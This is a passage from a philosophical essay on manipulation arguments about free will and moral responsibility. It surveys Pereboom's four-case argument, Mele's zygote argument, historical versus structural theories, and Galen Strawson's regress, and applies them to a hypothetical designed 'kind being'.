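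Plum's mind is supposed to work equally well in every case. He acts in character, and no irresistible desire drives him. He endorses the desire he acts on, which is what Frankfurt thought mattered. He is responsive to reasons, so he would have acted differently if he had seen good enough reasons to, and he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral considerations. Pereboom took these conditions from four compatibilist theories and had Plum meet all of them, so that no compatibilist could easily say her own theory was unaffected.

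Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum isn't responsible when the scientists produce his every thought. If none of the changes between that case and Case 4 makes a relevant difference, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for all four judgements is that the killing resulted from a deterministic process that began with things beyond Plum's control. He follows Spinoza, who wrote that people believe they are free because they know what they want but not what causes them to want it, and the scientists in his example make those causes easy to see.

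Mele disputes this explanation. According to Kearns, Mele devised versions of Pereboom's cases in which the manipulation doesn't determine what Plum does, and Plum still seems unfree. Suppose the scientists' equipment had a tiny chance of knocking Plum unconscious before he could kill anyone. Determinism would then be false, but it would be odd to blame Plum more because of that. So at least part of our unease about the scientists seems to have little to do with determinism.

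### Starting from the ordinary man

Compatibilists can give two kinds of reply to these arguments, which McKenna calls hard-line and soft-line. A hard-line reply is that the designed agent is responsible, or at least that nobody has shown he isn't. A soft-line reply is that he isn't responsible, but that he differs in some relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

McKenna advises compatibilists to prefer the hard-line reply wherever they can, although the soft-line reply sounds much easier to defend. If a compatibilist says that Plum lacks some feature that responsible people have, her opponent can usually rewrite the story so that Plum has it. To rule out every such revision, she would have to show that nobody could deliberately reproduce the causes of an ordinary free act. McKenna sees no convincing reason to think this is impossible.

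McKenna takes Pereboom's steps in the opposite order, beginning with the ordinary Plum of Case 4. This Plum can feel remorse for the killing or take pride in it. He resents insults, is grateful for favours, and grew up much as other people do. McKenna doesn't insist that he is responsible, because that is the question in dispute, but he argues that someone with an open mind about determinism should at least think that Plum may be. Pereboom has argued that strict training makes no relevant difference, so the Plum of Case 3 may be responsible too. The same reasoning applies to the Plum whom scientists programmed, and then to the one whose thoughts they produce from moment to moment.

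Pereboom replies that people can be undecided in two ways. Some believe that nothing could ever settle whether a determined man is responsible, and they can indeed remain undecided about the Plum whom scientists manipulate. But others are still inquiring. If they have a clear view about the manipulated Plum but not about the ordinary one, they can reasonably use the first case to help them decide the second.

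McKenna concedes that the case in which scientists manipulate Plum should move an undecided reader some way towards incompatibilism. He denies that it should settle the matter, because she can also learn from considering the cases in the reverse order. If she first pictured the manipulated Plum as a puppet and then realises that he has as rich a mind as anyone she knows, she should become less confident that he isn't responsible.

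McKenna adds that real life contains changes rather like manipulation. He borrows examples from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, such as a religious conversion or the birth of a child, which can transform someone's values without her choosing it. His own example is a woman whose parent died slowly of cancer during her childhood, when chemotherapy was new and brutal. She grew up believing that nobody should waste their life, and she regards that experience as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that most people would call her free and responsible, and that this counts against his view. But nobody gave her parent cancer in order to shape her, so her case won't persuade someone who thinks the scientists' plan is what undermines Plum's responsibility.

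In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer starts with an unplanned conception and then adds a plan. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. Determinism is true, and thirty years later Ernie performs his act with a mind that meets every compatibilist condition. Fischer thinks Ernie is responsible, but even if he isn't, the contraception is surely irrelevant. Fischer then changes the parents' intentions a little at a time. They might have wanted a baby, or a particular kind of baby. They might even have chosen the moment of conception because they believed, correctly, that it would lead their child to perform this very act. Fischer can't see how their intentions could affect Ernie's responsibility thirty years later. If they can't, replacing the couple with Diana shouldn't matter either.

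Fischer tells a similar story about a fertility clinic. A random-number generator decides that Mary will receive the clinic's available zygote, and a mindless robot implants it while she sleeps. In the second version, Diana has got into the clinic and implants the zygote herself, with detailed plans for Ernie's future. Everything else is the same. Fischer thinks that if Ernie can be responsible when the robot implants the zygote, he can be responsible when Diana does.

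Someone who considers John and Mary first can therefore conclude that Diana's Ernie is responsible, while someone who considers Diana first can conclude that John and Mary's Ernie isn't. Fischer calls this a dialectical stalemate, because the zygote argument gives us no reason to start with John and Mary rather than Diana. He compares it to a dispute about knowledge. If you start by assuming that you can't rule out being a brain in a vat, you may conclude that you don't know you have hands, but if you start from the belief that you have hands, you may conclude that you aren't a brain in a vat.

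Fischer claims that Diana's case shouldn't worry a compatibilist who already has good reasons for her view. He doesn't claim that his stories prove compatibilism. An incompatibilist can say that she never thought anyone in a deterministic universe was responsible, however they were conceived.

The stalemate is a bigger problem for settling whether determinism rules out responsibility than for settling whether the kind being can be responsible. Both sides hold that it makes no difference that somebody planned Ernie. If they are right, either the kind being and its neighbour can both be responsible for what they do, or determinism prevents both from being responsible. To hold the neighbour responsible but excuse the being merely because someone designed it, we would need a soft-line reply.

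### What a designer might add

Plum looks least like an ordinary person when the scientists produce his every state. Several critics, including Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, think this Plum is hardly an agent, because the scientists bypass his agency. Fischer also takes a soft line here. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if the scientists' interference ends at the beginning of his life, but not if they control him directly, because then the process behind his act is not his own. The same difference separates a maker who releases the kind being from one who resets its desires all evening.

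Pereboom has since changed the case. According to a summary by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, the scientists now press a button just before Plum begins to reason. This puts his brain into a state that makes his reasoning selfish, but he then reasons for himself. A compatibilist can't easily object that something from outside influenced him, since bad news or a missed meal can affect anyone similarly.

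Some critics object instead to the programmed Plum of Case 2, because he didn't acquire his way of reasoning by a suitable route. Others think the presence of another agent makes the difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) raises several challenges to a group of views on which being subject to someone else's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. The difficulty is to explain why another person's will should threaten our freedom and responsibility more than blind causes with exactly the same result.

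The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to explain this in 2017 with a theory of causation. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Suppose that Danny, whose parents conceived him in the ordinary way, finds a wallet and decides to keep the $500 in it. Manny, whom Diana designed, does the same. Both men's decisions cause the thefts, since if either had decided to return the money, he would have returned it. But many earlier events also cause the thefts. Deery and Nahmias say the source of an act is the cause most strongly linked to it, and that someone is free and responsible only if his own decision-making is the source of his act.

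In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick separate two tests that Deery and Nahmias use to measure this strength. A cause is more reliable if a wider range of changes to it would predictably change the effect. It is more stable if its link to the effect would survive a wider range of changes in the circumstances. Diana's advantage over Manny lies mostly in stability, which we can test by holding each cause fixed, changing something else, and asking whether the theft still happens.

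| Change in circumstances | Danny decides to keep the money | Danny grows from the same zygote | Diana plans for Manny to keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains that day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good teacher made him more honest as a boy | Yes | No | Yes |
| His sister phones with exciting news and distracts him from the wallet | No | No | Yes |

A more honest Danny probably wouldn't decide to keep the money, but if he did, he would keep it. So the teacher breaks the link between his zygote and the theft, but not the link between his decision and the theft. This makes his decision the more stable of the two causes, even if determinism is true. With Manny, the most stable cause is Diana's plan. She would have foreseen the teacher and made a slightly different zygote, or foreseen the phone call and arranged for Manny to switch off his phone earlier in the day. Blind causes don't make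 adjustments like these to secure a particular result. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Danny can be fully responsible for his theft and that Manny can't.

### Diana acts once and withdraws

The phone call may seem to prove the opposite, because Diana did all her work thirty years earlier and can't step in if something unexpected happens. The philosopher Marius Usher objects that if it rained on the day of the theft, she could do nothing about it. Tierney and Glick reply that we should imagine a universe in which it was always going to rain, not one in which Diana makes a zygote for a dry day and it then rains. Diana would have known about the rain when she made the zygote, and would have planned for it.

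This brings Diana within the account, but only because of how much she knows. Once she has made the zygote, it develops exactly as it would have if it had formed by chance. She is a more stable cause than Manny's decision because she would have acted differently thirty years ago if she had foreseen a different future. Fischer could fairly ask why that should matter to Manny's responsibility, when nothing Manny thinks or does that day would be different without her.

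The kind being's maker knows much less. She didn't know that the neighbour's wife would die, or on which evening he would need company. If a burst pipe had kept the being at home that night, she would not have foreseen or prevented it. The being's judgement that the neighbour needed company is a much more stable cause of the visit than anything its maker intended. Deery and Nahmias would say that if Diana couldn't ensure the theft, Manny, like Danny, could be responsible for it. So even on a theory that gives great weight to the designer's plan, the kind being can be responsible for its visit.

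Deery and Nahmias's account also depends on the manipulator having intentions. Pereboom and Mele have both replaced manipulators with machines or force fields that come into existence by chance and produce the same result. Deery and Nahmias would have to say that the victim can be responsible in these cases. That is consistent, but someone who thought Plum was not to blame when scientists pressed the button may well think the same if a machine that arose by chance did it.

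Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different people. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday and does so. The assassin's decision is more reliable because the murder would have changed accordingly if he had chosen another day or method, whereas the boss chose only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable because paying for the murder gives the assassin a reason to find another way if the first plan fails. If the source is the person whose decision is more stable, the assassin is not responsible for a murder he planned and committed. If reliability is the test instead, the boss is not responsible, and Diana loses the advantage that was supposed to make her the source of Manny's theft.

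Deery and Nahmias allow two people to share responsibility when their decisions are equally strong causes. But the boss and the assassin both seem fully responsible even if one decision is the stronger cause. Torek agrees in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* that when several people work towards the same goal, responsibility usually multiplies and doesn't go only to the strongest cause. This makes it harder to infer from Diana's responsibility that Manny isn't responsible.

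### Is nature like Diana?

Diana can plan a theft thirty years ahead because she can predict everything. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism doesn't imply that anyone could do this in a world with laws like ours. Huoranszki (2021) argues in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that Diana can control Ernie by choosing his zygote only if the universe starts out in a very unusual state, and that this state, not determinism, threatens Ernie's responsibility.

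These arguments show that determinism alone wouldn't give anyone Diana's power. Defenders of the zygote argument can reply that they never said it would. They use Diana, as Pereboom uses his scientists, to make us notice that Ernie's act follows from things he didn't choose. The same would be true of an ordinary person's acts in a deterministic universe.

Torek tries to answer her by examining how an act follows from the past. To predict a theft thirty years ahead, Diana would need a description of the universe in microscopic detail. On our best theories, deterministic laws at that level run in both directions, so one could work out the past as well as the future from a complete description of the present. If Danny had returned the wallet, then, the microscopic past would have been different. Torek concludes that this past isn't an obstacle that would be there whatever Danny did. Diana, by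 contrast, would have found another way to bring about the theft whatever Manny's reasons had been.

Torek compares Danny with a woman who leaves for work at eight o'clock. Her movement stirs the air, and if she had left a second earlier, a different snowflake would have blown off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks later. She has no control over the snow, but nobody would conclude from this that she has no control over when she leaves. Torek thinks the link between an act and its microscopic past is no more of a threat to the agent's control. Many people will still feel that the past is different because it has already happened. He replies that this feeling comes from our experience of large events, such as battles and birthdays, and that we have wrongly extended it to atoms. His argument relies heavily on a disputed reading of physics, but it describes a difference between Diana and nature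 that would be hard to remove by changing the story again.

### Why is Ernie unfree?

Kearns asks what is supposed to explain Ernie's lack of freedom, and takes neither the hard line nor the soft line. If the explanation is that causes determined everything Ernie does, the zygote argument is circular. If the explanation requires both determinism and Diana's manipulation, then determinism alone isn't enough to make someone unfree, so an ordinary determined person may be free.

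The remaining possibility is that Diana's manipulation would make Ernie unfree even without determinism. We could test this by adding chance to his universe, such as a small risk every few seconds that he will collapse. But Mele's reason for treating Ernie like an ordinary person was that the past and the laws of nature determined both their lives. Once chance enters Ernie's life, that reason no longer applies, and we have no grounds for thinking that determinism makes ordinary people unfree as Diana's manipulation does Ernie.

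A defender might say, without explanation, that Ernie just seems unfree. Kearns replies with stories in which Diana's plan goes wrong. In one, she miscalculates and Ernie leads a life unlike the one she wanted. In another, her mistake lets Ernie discover the plan, and he rebels and lives differently. These Ernies also live in deterministic universes, but Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call them unfree. If so, we doubt the original Ernie's freedom largely because Diana secretly got what she wanted. Pereboom could say that her success merely draws our attention to causes that are always there. But the rebel's story draws attention to them too, since Diana's mistake caused his rebellion, and he still seems free.

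Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney, in "Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism" (2022), present a different dilemma on behalf of compatibilists who follow P. F. Strawson. Determinism would apply to everybody, but manipulation stories usually have one victim living among normal people. We already excuse people in exceptional circumstances, such as someone acting under hypnosis, without giving up praising and blaming everyone else. A judgement about one exceptional person is therefore weak evidence about what to do if everyone is in the same position. If Diana instead designed the whole population, the comparison with determinism would be fairer, but it would be much less obvious that people who found out would have to stop resenting and thanking one another. This argument defends the responsibility of ordinary people better than that of the kind being, which may be the only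 designed agent in its community.

Kristin Mickelson, who published as Demetriou in 2010, has questioned whether Mele's conclusion follows from his premises. In *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, Mickelson (2015) points out that if Ernie isn't free, and ordinary people in deterministic universes are no different, it follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. It doesn't follow that determinism is the reason, just as a ward need not be the cause when every patient on it has a fever.

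Mickelson calls the weaker conclusion incompossibilism, the view that free will and determinism can't exist together, and reserves "incompatibilism" for the view that determinism takes free will away. One of Mele's later versions of the argument concludes only that no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything, and she accepts that this follows from its premises. She argues that reaching the stronger conclusion also requires showing that determinism best explains why Ernie isn't free. Mickelson (2020) reports in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* that Gabriel De Marco has granted that the original argument is invalid for the reasons she gave. The weaker conclusion would still be a problem for compatibilists, because it would mean that nobody is responsible if determinism is true.

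Mickelson thinks there may be a better explanation, which she takes from Galen Strawson. He argues that people could be truly responsible for what they do only if they were the ultimate origin of their own natures. Nobody can be, not even God, since a being would have to exist already in order to create itself. Our basic natures are therefore a matter of luck, which philosophers call constitutive luck, and they would be even in a universe full of chance. If this explains why Ernie isn't free, the reason is neither determinism nor Diana. The kind being would lack free will, but so would its neighbour and its maker, because none of them created themselves.

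## Does it matter how an agent came by its values?

Nobody creates the nature they start life with, but most adults have had years to question the values they grew up with, and have kept some and dropped others. Someone who wakes up with values that a brainwasher installed overnight has had no chance to do this. On a historical view, this difference can determine whether an agent is responsible for what it does, whereas on a structural view, responsibility depends only on how the agent's mind is organised when it acts.

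Both sides can agree that history matters in one way. Imagine two drivers who are too drunk to control their cars. One chose to get drunk and drive home. Kidnappers forced two bottles of tequila down the other's throat and put her behind the wheel. If both crash, only the first is responsible, because of what she did earlier in the evening. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, calls this derivative responsibility and thinks every credible theory has to allow for it. The dispute is about direct responsibility, which doesn't come entirely from an agent's responsibility for something else.

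### Frankfurt and the neurologist

Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of a structural view. Roughly, he thinks someone is responsible for an act if he did it because he wanted to and wholeheartedly endorsed that desire. For example, a man who drinks and is glad to be a drinker wholeheartedly endorses his desire to drink, but a man who drinks while wishing he could resist the craving does not.

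The philosopher Don Locke objected in 1975 that a devil or a neurologist could put someone into exactly this state. Frankfurt replied that if a person identifies with the desires that move him, it doesn't matter what caused him to have them or to identify with them. In a later reply to Fischer, he added that the desires must fit reasonably well into the rest of the person's mind, since otherwise they are foreign to him. But he accepted that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what he did as a result. Frankfurt said that circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether nature or another person arranged them. In his view, a person's bad character warrants treating him accordingly, unless he has that character against his will.

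Oddly, this implies that a gentle man can disown a single urge to hit people if the neurologist gives him one, but is responsible for his bullying if the neurologist goes further and makes him a contented bully.

Robert Kane uses the example of B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), about a community whose members can do whatever they choose because its founder, Frazier, has had them taught since childhood to choose only what they can have. Nobody coerces or punishes them, they are thoroughly satisfied with themselves, and Frazier calls the community the freest place on earth. Kane thinks most people would rightly say that its members lack a deeper kind of freedom, because their conditioners created their purposes. Kane is a libertarian, but a compatibilist may share his unease. She would then need to explain what is wrong with Frazier's methods that isn't also wrong with every other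 cause of what people want.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the standard case for a historical view. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth, her equally talented colleague, values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered carefully over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values.

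Beth knows nothing about this. She is surprised to find philosophy so absorbing and her friends so dull, and decides that she must have grown tired of her old life without noticing. When she examines her new values, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele still thinks that Ann does her work freely and that Beth, to a significant extent, does not. Since their minds now match in every relevant respect, he concludes that the difference in freedom must come from how their minds came to be that way.

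McKenna adapts the case so that both women could still act differently, and each must choose between working on an article all weekend and going to a beloved sister's wedding. Suppose Beth stays in the office, and her sister is furious but then finds out about the dean. Most of us would expect the sister to redirect much of her anger at the dean.

A structuralist can explain some of this without excusing Beth. McKenna points out that Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, since Ann is also responsible for having become someone who would miss a wedding. Beth is the victim of a serious wrong, as Nomy Arpaly has argued, and we may confuse our sympathy for her with a judgement that she isn't to blame. And if we vividly imagine the new Beth using all Ann's powers of reasoning and self-control to cheat us out of our savings, resentment may seem more appropriate.

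In Mele's harder version, the brainwashers restore the old Beth immediately after she acts. Blaming her then seems quite wrong. McKenna answers that blaming someone who has just fallen into a coma is also pointless, though she may deserve it. But the old Beth, unlike the woman in the coma, can hear us blame her. Blaming her seems unfair because she never chose to become the woman who missed the wedding, and that is a fact about her history.

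Some structuralists are not persuaded even by this. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* quotes a variation by Manuel Vargas in which Beth has evil values for just one day. Vargas thinks she is responsible for the evil she does that day, even if she is back to her old self the next.

### Values an agent cannot shed

Mele needs a condition that Ann meets and Beth does not. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä quote the one he gave in 1995, on which an agent authentically has a value over a period only if she is not compelled to have it during that period, except by a compulsion she arranged herself.

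Compulsion requires that the value be unsheddable during that period, which for Mele means, very roughly, that the agent can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it. McKenna suspects that most of our important values are like this. He says he could not simply stop caring about his wife's welfare. So being unsheddable can't be enough to make a value inauthentic. Ann's devotion to philosophy may be unsheddable too, but she built it up by reflecting on her life, whereas Beth acquired hers in a way that bypassed her capacity to consider the value and reject it. The clause about arranging the compulsion exempts people who bring it on themselves. If a smoker pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes, the condition gives us no reason to call the disgust inauthentic.

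This seems to leave out designed agents, who had no earlier capacities for anyone to bypass. Mele therefore imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values and reasons for identifying with them. The devil bypasses no capacities, but Mele thinks we can still reasonably regard the agent as compelled to have these values, which he calls compelled innate attitudes. He extends the idea to agents whose values someone engineers after they come into existence but before they have any relevant control over their own minds. Hakli and Mäkelä apply it to robots, whose reward functions they regard as compelled values.

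If the kind being can't shed its kindness, then, its kindness is not authentically its own, even though no earlier self lost anything when its maker installed it. But Mele also says that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. Evolution gives infants strong attachments before they can reflect on anything, and some of these may last for life. It is hard to see why what the devil instilled should count as compelled when what nature instills does not. If both count, the condition casts doubt on the values of many more people than Beth.

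Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, relies on a narrower principle. It says that someone is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, his values kept him from even wanting to do anything of the kind.
2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the act attractive to him.
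4. Because of his new values, he could no more do otherwise than Luther could recant, or else he could do otherwise only because of values that the manipulators had implanted and that are radically unlike his old ones.

If brainwashers turn a very nice woman who worked hard to become nice into a ruthless killer overnight, the principle excuses her. It doesn't excuse the kind being, which had no earlier values for its maker to overturn. But the being may have some other excuse, so this doesn't show that it is responsible.

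### Taking responsibility for oneself

Mele's principle requires only the absence of a bad history, whereas John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), require a good one. They think that an agent is responsible for an act only if the act comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning, that is suitably responsive to reasons and is also the agent's own. She makes the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her choices affect the world, and see herself as a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude when she acts from that mechanism. She must also base these beliefs appropriately on her evidence.

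A person can take responsibility for how they make decisions without announcing it. For example, a boy who pulls his sister's hair, sees her cry and gets scolded gradually learns that people hold him to account. Beth had gone through this process with her old way of deciding what to do, but not with the one the brainwashers gave her.

Mele doubts that the third requirement, the historical one, matters. He imagines Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for a charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him credit on the grounds that his new belief came from surgeons and not from his past experience. Other critics attack the second requirement. A swindler would not obviously be innocent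 just because he sincerely thought that nobody could fairly resent him.

McKenna proposes a more modest condition. He imagines a second Ann, the child of two obsessive professors, who absorbed their values without ever seriously considering them. Nobody bypassed her capacities, and she made no effort to form her own character. If brainwashers now replaced her values, they would not destroy anything she had worked for. McKenna suggests that she would still not be responsible for acting on the new values, because the brainwashers would have taken away her opportunity to decide for herself what to value. He therefore holds that a responsible agent must have had the opportunity to use her abilities to shape her own values, and must not have acquired any of her unsheddable values in a way that bypassed her ability to assess them.

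He finds this very appealing but does not commit to it in the 2012 paper, partly because it may excuse too many people. It isn't clear how many of us had a real opportunity to assess our values, and those who did often knew too little to foresee what sort of people their choices would make them.

### A child whose parents raised her to be honest

Suppose a girl's parents praise her for owning up to a broken cup, tell her off for lying and explain why people need to trust one another. At twenty, she gets too much change in a shop and hands it back. Frankfurt would call her responsible if she is wholehearted about her honesty, whatever her parents did. But he would have to say the same about a wholehearted bigot whose parents drilled him to despise foreigners and punished him whenever he asked questions.

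The historical views can distinguish these two upbringings. The girl's parents gave her reasons and let her see the effects of lying, so she could take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense and had the opportunity that McKenna requires. The bigot's parents did their best to deny him that opportunity. A historical view can't sensibly require that other people had no part in forming an agent's values. Copp (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without the influence of family, friends and culture, we might not have had any values.

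Historical views have more trouble with a child's first responsible act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that very young children are not responsible agents. So when a child first becomes responsible for something small, such as a kindness to a playmate, she acts from values for which she is not responsible. Mele compares Mickey, a nice little boy at this stage, with Mike, a rascal whose values manipulators replaced with Mickey's while he slept. The next day, both are kind to a playmate. McKenna has argued about a similar pair that each child's starting values are a matter of dumb luck, so how the children got them can't matter yet.

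Mele thinks it does matter. Mickey had learned a little from the consequences of his behaviour and had adjusted it, so he had some control over his values, though not enough to be responsible for them. Cyr replies that if neither child is responsible for his values, this limited control can't make only one of them responsible for the kindness. Mele's view is more attractive if we reverse the story and give Mickey the rascal's values, because blaming him for the unkind things he then did would seem unfair. But many of us would hesitate to blame a child that young however he came by his values.

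### An adult made a second ago

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy. Davidson denies that it has any thoughts, because thoughts get their content partly from the thinker's past dealings with the world, and Swampman has had none. If he is right, Swampman has no values and isn't an agent, so we can't use it to test theories of responsibility. But his view of thought is controversial, and other philosophers have continued to imagine agents who come into existence fully formed.

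McKenna's example is a woman called Suzie Instant. A god creates her in a deterministic universe as a healthy thirty-year-old with ordinary self-control, some unsheddable values and a full set of false memories. She believes she worked for years to acquire her values. In another universe, the god creates only a zygote, which grows up in the normal way into Suzie Normal. At thirty, Suzie Normal is exactly like Suzie Instant. Both face the same choice and act on the same unsheddable value, though each could have acted against it.

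A compatibilist will find it hard to deny that Suzie Normal is responsible. McKenna can't see why it should matter that the causes of Suzie Instant's choice took a moment rather than thirty years. On Frankfurt's view, it wouldn't matter. Fischer and Ravizza have to say that Suzie Instant isn't responsible, because she has no evidence from her own past on which to base her view of herself. They could reply that the thirty years matter because Suzie Normal spent some of them finding out what her values led to. But Suzie Instant is just as ready to respond to a good reason, and it would be strange if someone she robbed couldn't blame her until she had lived for a few years.

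Mele's negative principle lets him excuse Beth while leaving Suzie's case open. McKenna thinks this position is unstable. Suzie has never had an opportunity to shape her own values, so if bypassing Beth's capacities is bad because it deprives her of that opportunity, we should excuse both or neither.

Mele says he has no firm view about such cases. His own instant agents are "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of a normal adult's psychology, wake up, and live for at most a minute. He suspects that we find these stories hard to judge because what would be the agent's first responsible act can be an adult deed as serious as murder, while a child's would be something like helping a friend find his shoes. That seems a good reason not to rely much on our reactions to Suzie.

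### A designed agent that can revise its values

The kind being's maker released it some years before the neighbour's wife died, so at the time of the visit it was no longer an instant agent. People had thanked it, and some had complained. By then it could have taken responsibility for how it makes decisions, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, even if it hadn't done so on the day it left the workshop. It had also been given the opportunity that McKenna's condition requires.

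If an agent designed to be kind can shed its kindness, Mele's 1995 condition doesn't rule out its being kind autonomously. Mele describes an agent called Athena, who magically comes into existence with a rich set of values and can get rid of any of them as easily as we can resist a weak desire. He sees nothing to stop her from having those values autonomously, even in her first moment, though he doesn't claim that such a being is possible. The kind agent doesn't need Athena's powers, because Mele doesn't count a value as compelled if the agent can voluntarily bring about conditions that would enable her to shed it, for instance by seeking out people who might change her mind.

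Still, the being has to judge its values by some standard. When it decided that its visits were making people dependent, it relied on a concern for their good that also came from its maker. If that concern is unsheddable, Mele's extension to innate attitudes counts against the being. So does the second half of McKenna's condition, because the being couldn't assess anything when its maker installed the concern. One could reply that the woman whose parents raised her to be honest is not much better off. She may question her loyalty to a friend because it requires her to lie, and question her honesty when it hurts someone, but she can't suspend all her values at once and still have a reason to prefer one to another. If the being can likewise question each of its values in light of the others, it is hard to see what freedom she has that the being lacks.

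For Frankfurt, an agent's responsibility does not depend on how it came by its values. On his view, a created being is responsible from its first wholehearted act, even if its maker made it cruel and incapable of change. This may seem too harsh, partly because the cruel being never had a chance to become anything else.

### Responsible to a degree

Cyr proposes a compromise that he calls history-sensitive structuralism. On his view, an agent's history can't by itself stop the agent from being responsible, but it can make the agent less responsible. He argues that control comes in degrees and that luck reduces it. Beth is responsible for staying at the office, but less so than Ann, because Beth has the values she acts on largely by luck. As she tests those values and keeps or changes them, she gains more control over what she is like, and her responsibility increases.

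This view explains why we often blame a film villain less, but still blame him, after learning about his childhood. It also avoids drawing a sharp line between manipulation and mere influence. Mele describes Carl, who is trying to give up snacks. A prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl an urge no stronger than the ones he usually resists, and Carl gives in. Mele and Cyr both hold him responsible. Cyr then imagines making the message gradually more powerful, and thinks Carl's responsibility should shrink along with his control instead of disappearing at some exact point.

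McKenna has suggested to Cyr that responsibility might depend on the quality of someone's will rather than how much control he had. Two people who do the same wrong with the same malice may then be equally to blame, whatever made them malicious. This seems plausible if we are asking what an act shows about someone, but less so if we are asking how much he deserves to suffer for it. On Cyr's account, the kind being was slightly responsible for its first good deed and much more so for the visit to the neighbour.

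### Galen Strawson's regress

Anyone who says that history matters has to say how far back it matters. If Beth is excused because she didn't choose her new values, perhaps Ann should be too, because she didn't choose the values with which she began choosing. McKenna mentions the worry that historical views play into incompatibilists' hands in this way. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, follows the thought to its end in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994). His argument goes roughly as follows:

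1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on what you are like mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what you do, you must therefore be truly responsible for what you are like, at least in the respects that matter.
3. To be truly responsible for what you are like, you must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of principles or preferences you already had.
4. To be truly responsible for that choice, you must have chosen those principles too, on the basis of earlier ones, and so on without end.
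5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose a woman in a shop returns money because she is honest. Perhaps she resolved at fifteen to be more honest, but she did so because she already cared about being trustworthy. If we keep asking where each concern came from, we reach her parents, her genes or chance, none of which she chose. Kant called the ground of our most basic moral choice inscrutable, but Galen Strawson concludes that no such choice is possible.

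Libertarians such as Kane try to stop the regress by appealing to undetermined choices that help form the agent's character, like those he thinks Luther made earlier in life. Strawson would answer that the agent didn't choose the reasons she had for each option, and that if those reasons left the outcome open, the outcome was a matter of luck.

Mele rejects a general principle close to the second step, that nobody is responsible for an act unless he is responsible for some part of the state of mind that produced it. If children ever become responsible for what they do, the principle is false, because a child's first responsible act must come from a state of mind for which she isn't yet responsible. A sceptic can reply that no child ever becomes responsible, so the argument won't persuade her. But it shows how much she needs the second step, and it gives people who feel sure that some adults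 are responsible a reason to doubt that step. Mele suggests that a weaker principle may be true, that someone with no responsibility at all for his state of mind lacks full-blown responsibility for what he does. This would allow small children some responsibility for their small good deeds, but not full-blown responsibility.

Cyr adds an account of how responsibility could grow from there. He borrows Joel Feinberg's idea that a child plays a small part in shaping herself almost from birth, and a larger part as she gets older. Marcela Herdova objects that we can't rationally choose major changes in our values, because we can appreciate the reasons that would justify them only afterwards. Cyr grants this for the sake of argument and replies that small changes are enough. Strawson could still say that each small change depends on what the child was already like, so the account only divides the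 regress into smaller steps. Cyr's account answers him only if we have already rejected his demand that the child be responsible for her starting point.

Much depends on what "truly responsible" means. Strawson has in mind the kind of responsibility that would make sense of God rewarding some people with heaven and punishing others with eternal torment in hell. It is quite plausible that nobody could deserve hell for acting on a character he didn't ultimately choose, so the argument is a serious threat to basic desert, but it is much less of a threat to answerability. If the woman's brother asks why she gave back money that the family needed, she can tell him, and he can argue with her, although neither of them chose to be the kind of person who would care about the answer.

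## What do people judge about designed agents?

Manipulation arguments assume that most readers will judge a designed agent not to be responsible. A brother who demands an explanation from his sister doesn't first ask where her honesty came from, but if he learned that a scientist had planned it before she was born, he might wonder whether he was arguing with the right person. Over the past two decades, researchers have tested the assumption about readers' judgments by presenting stories about designed agents to people with no training in philosophy.

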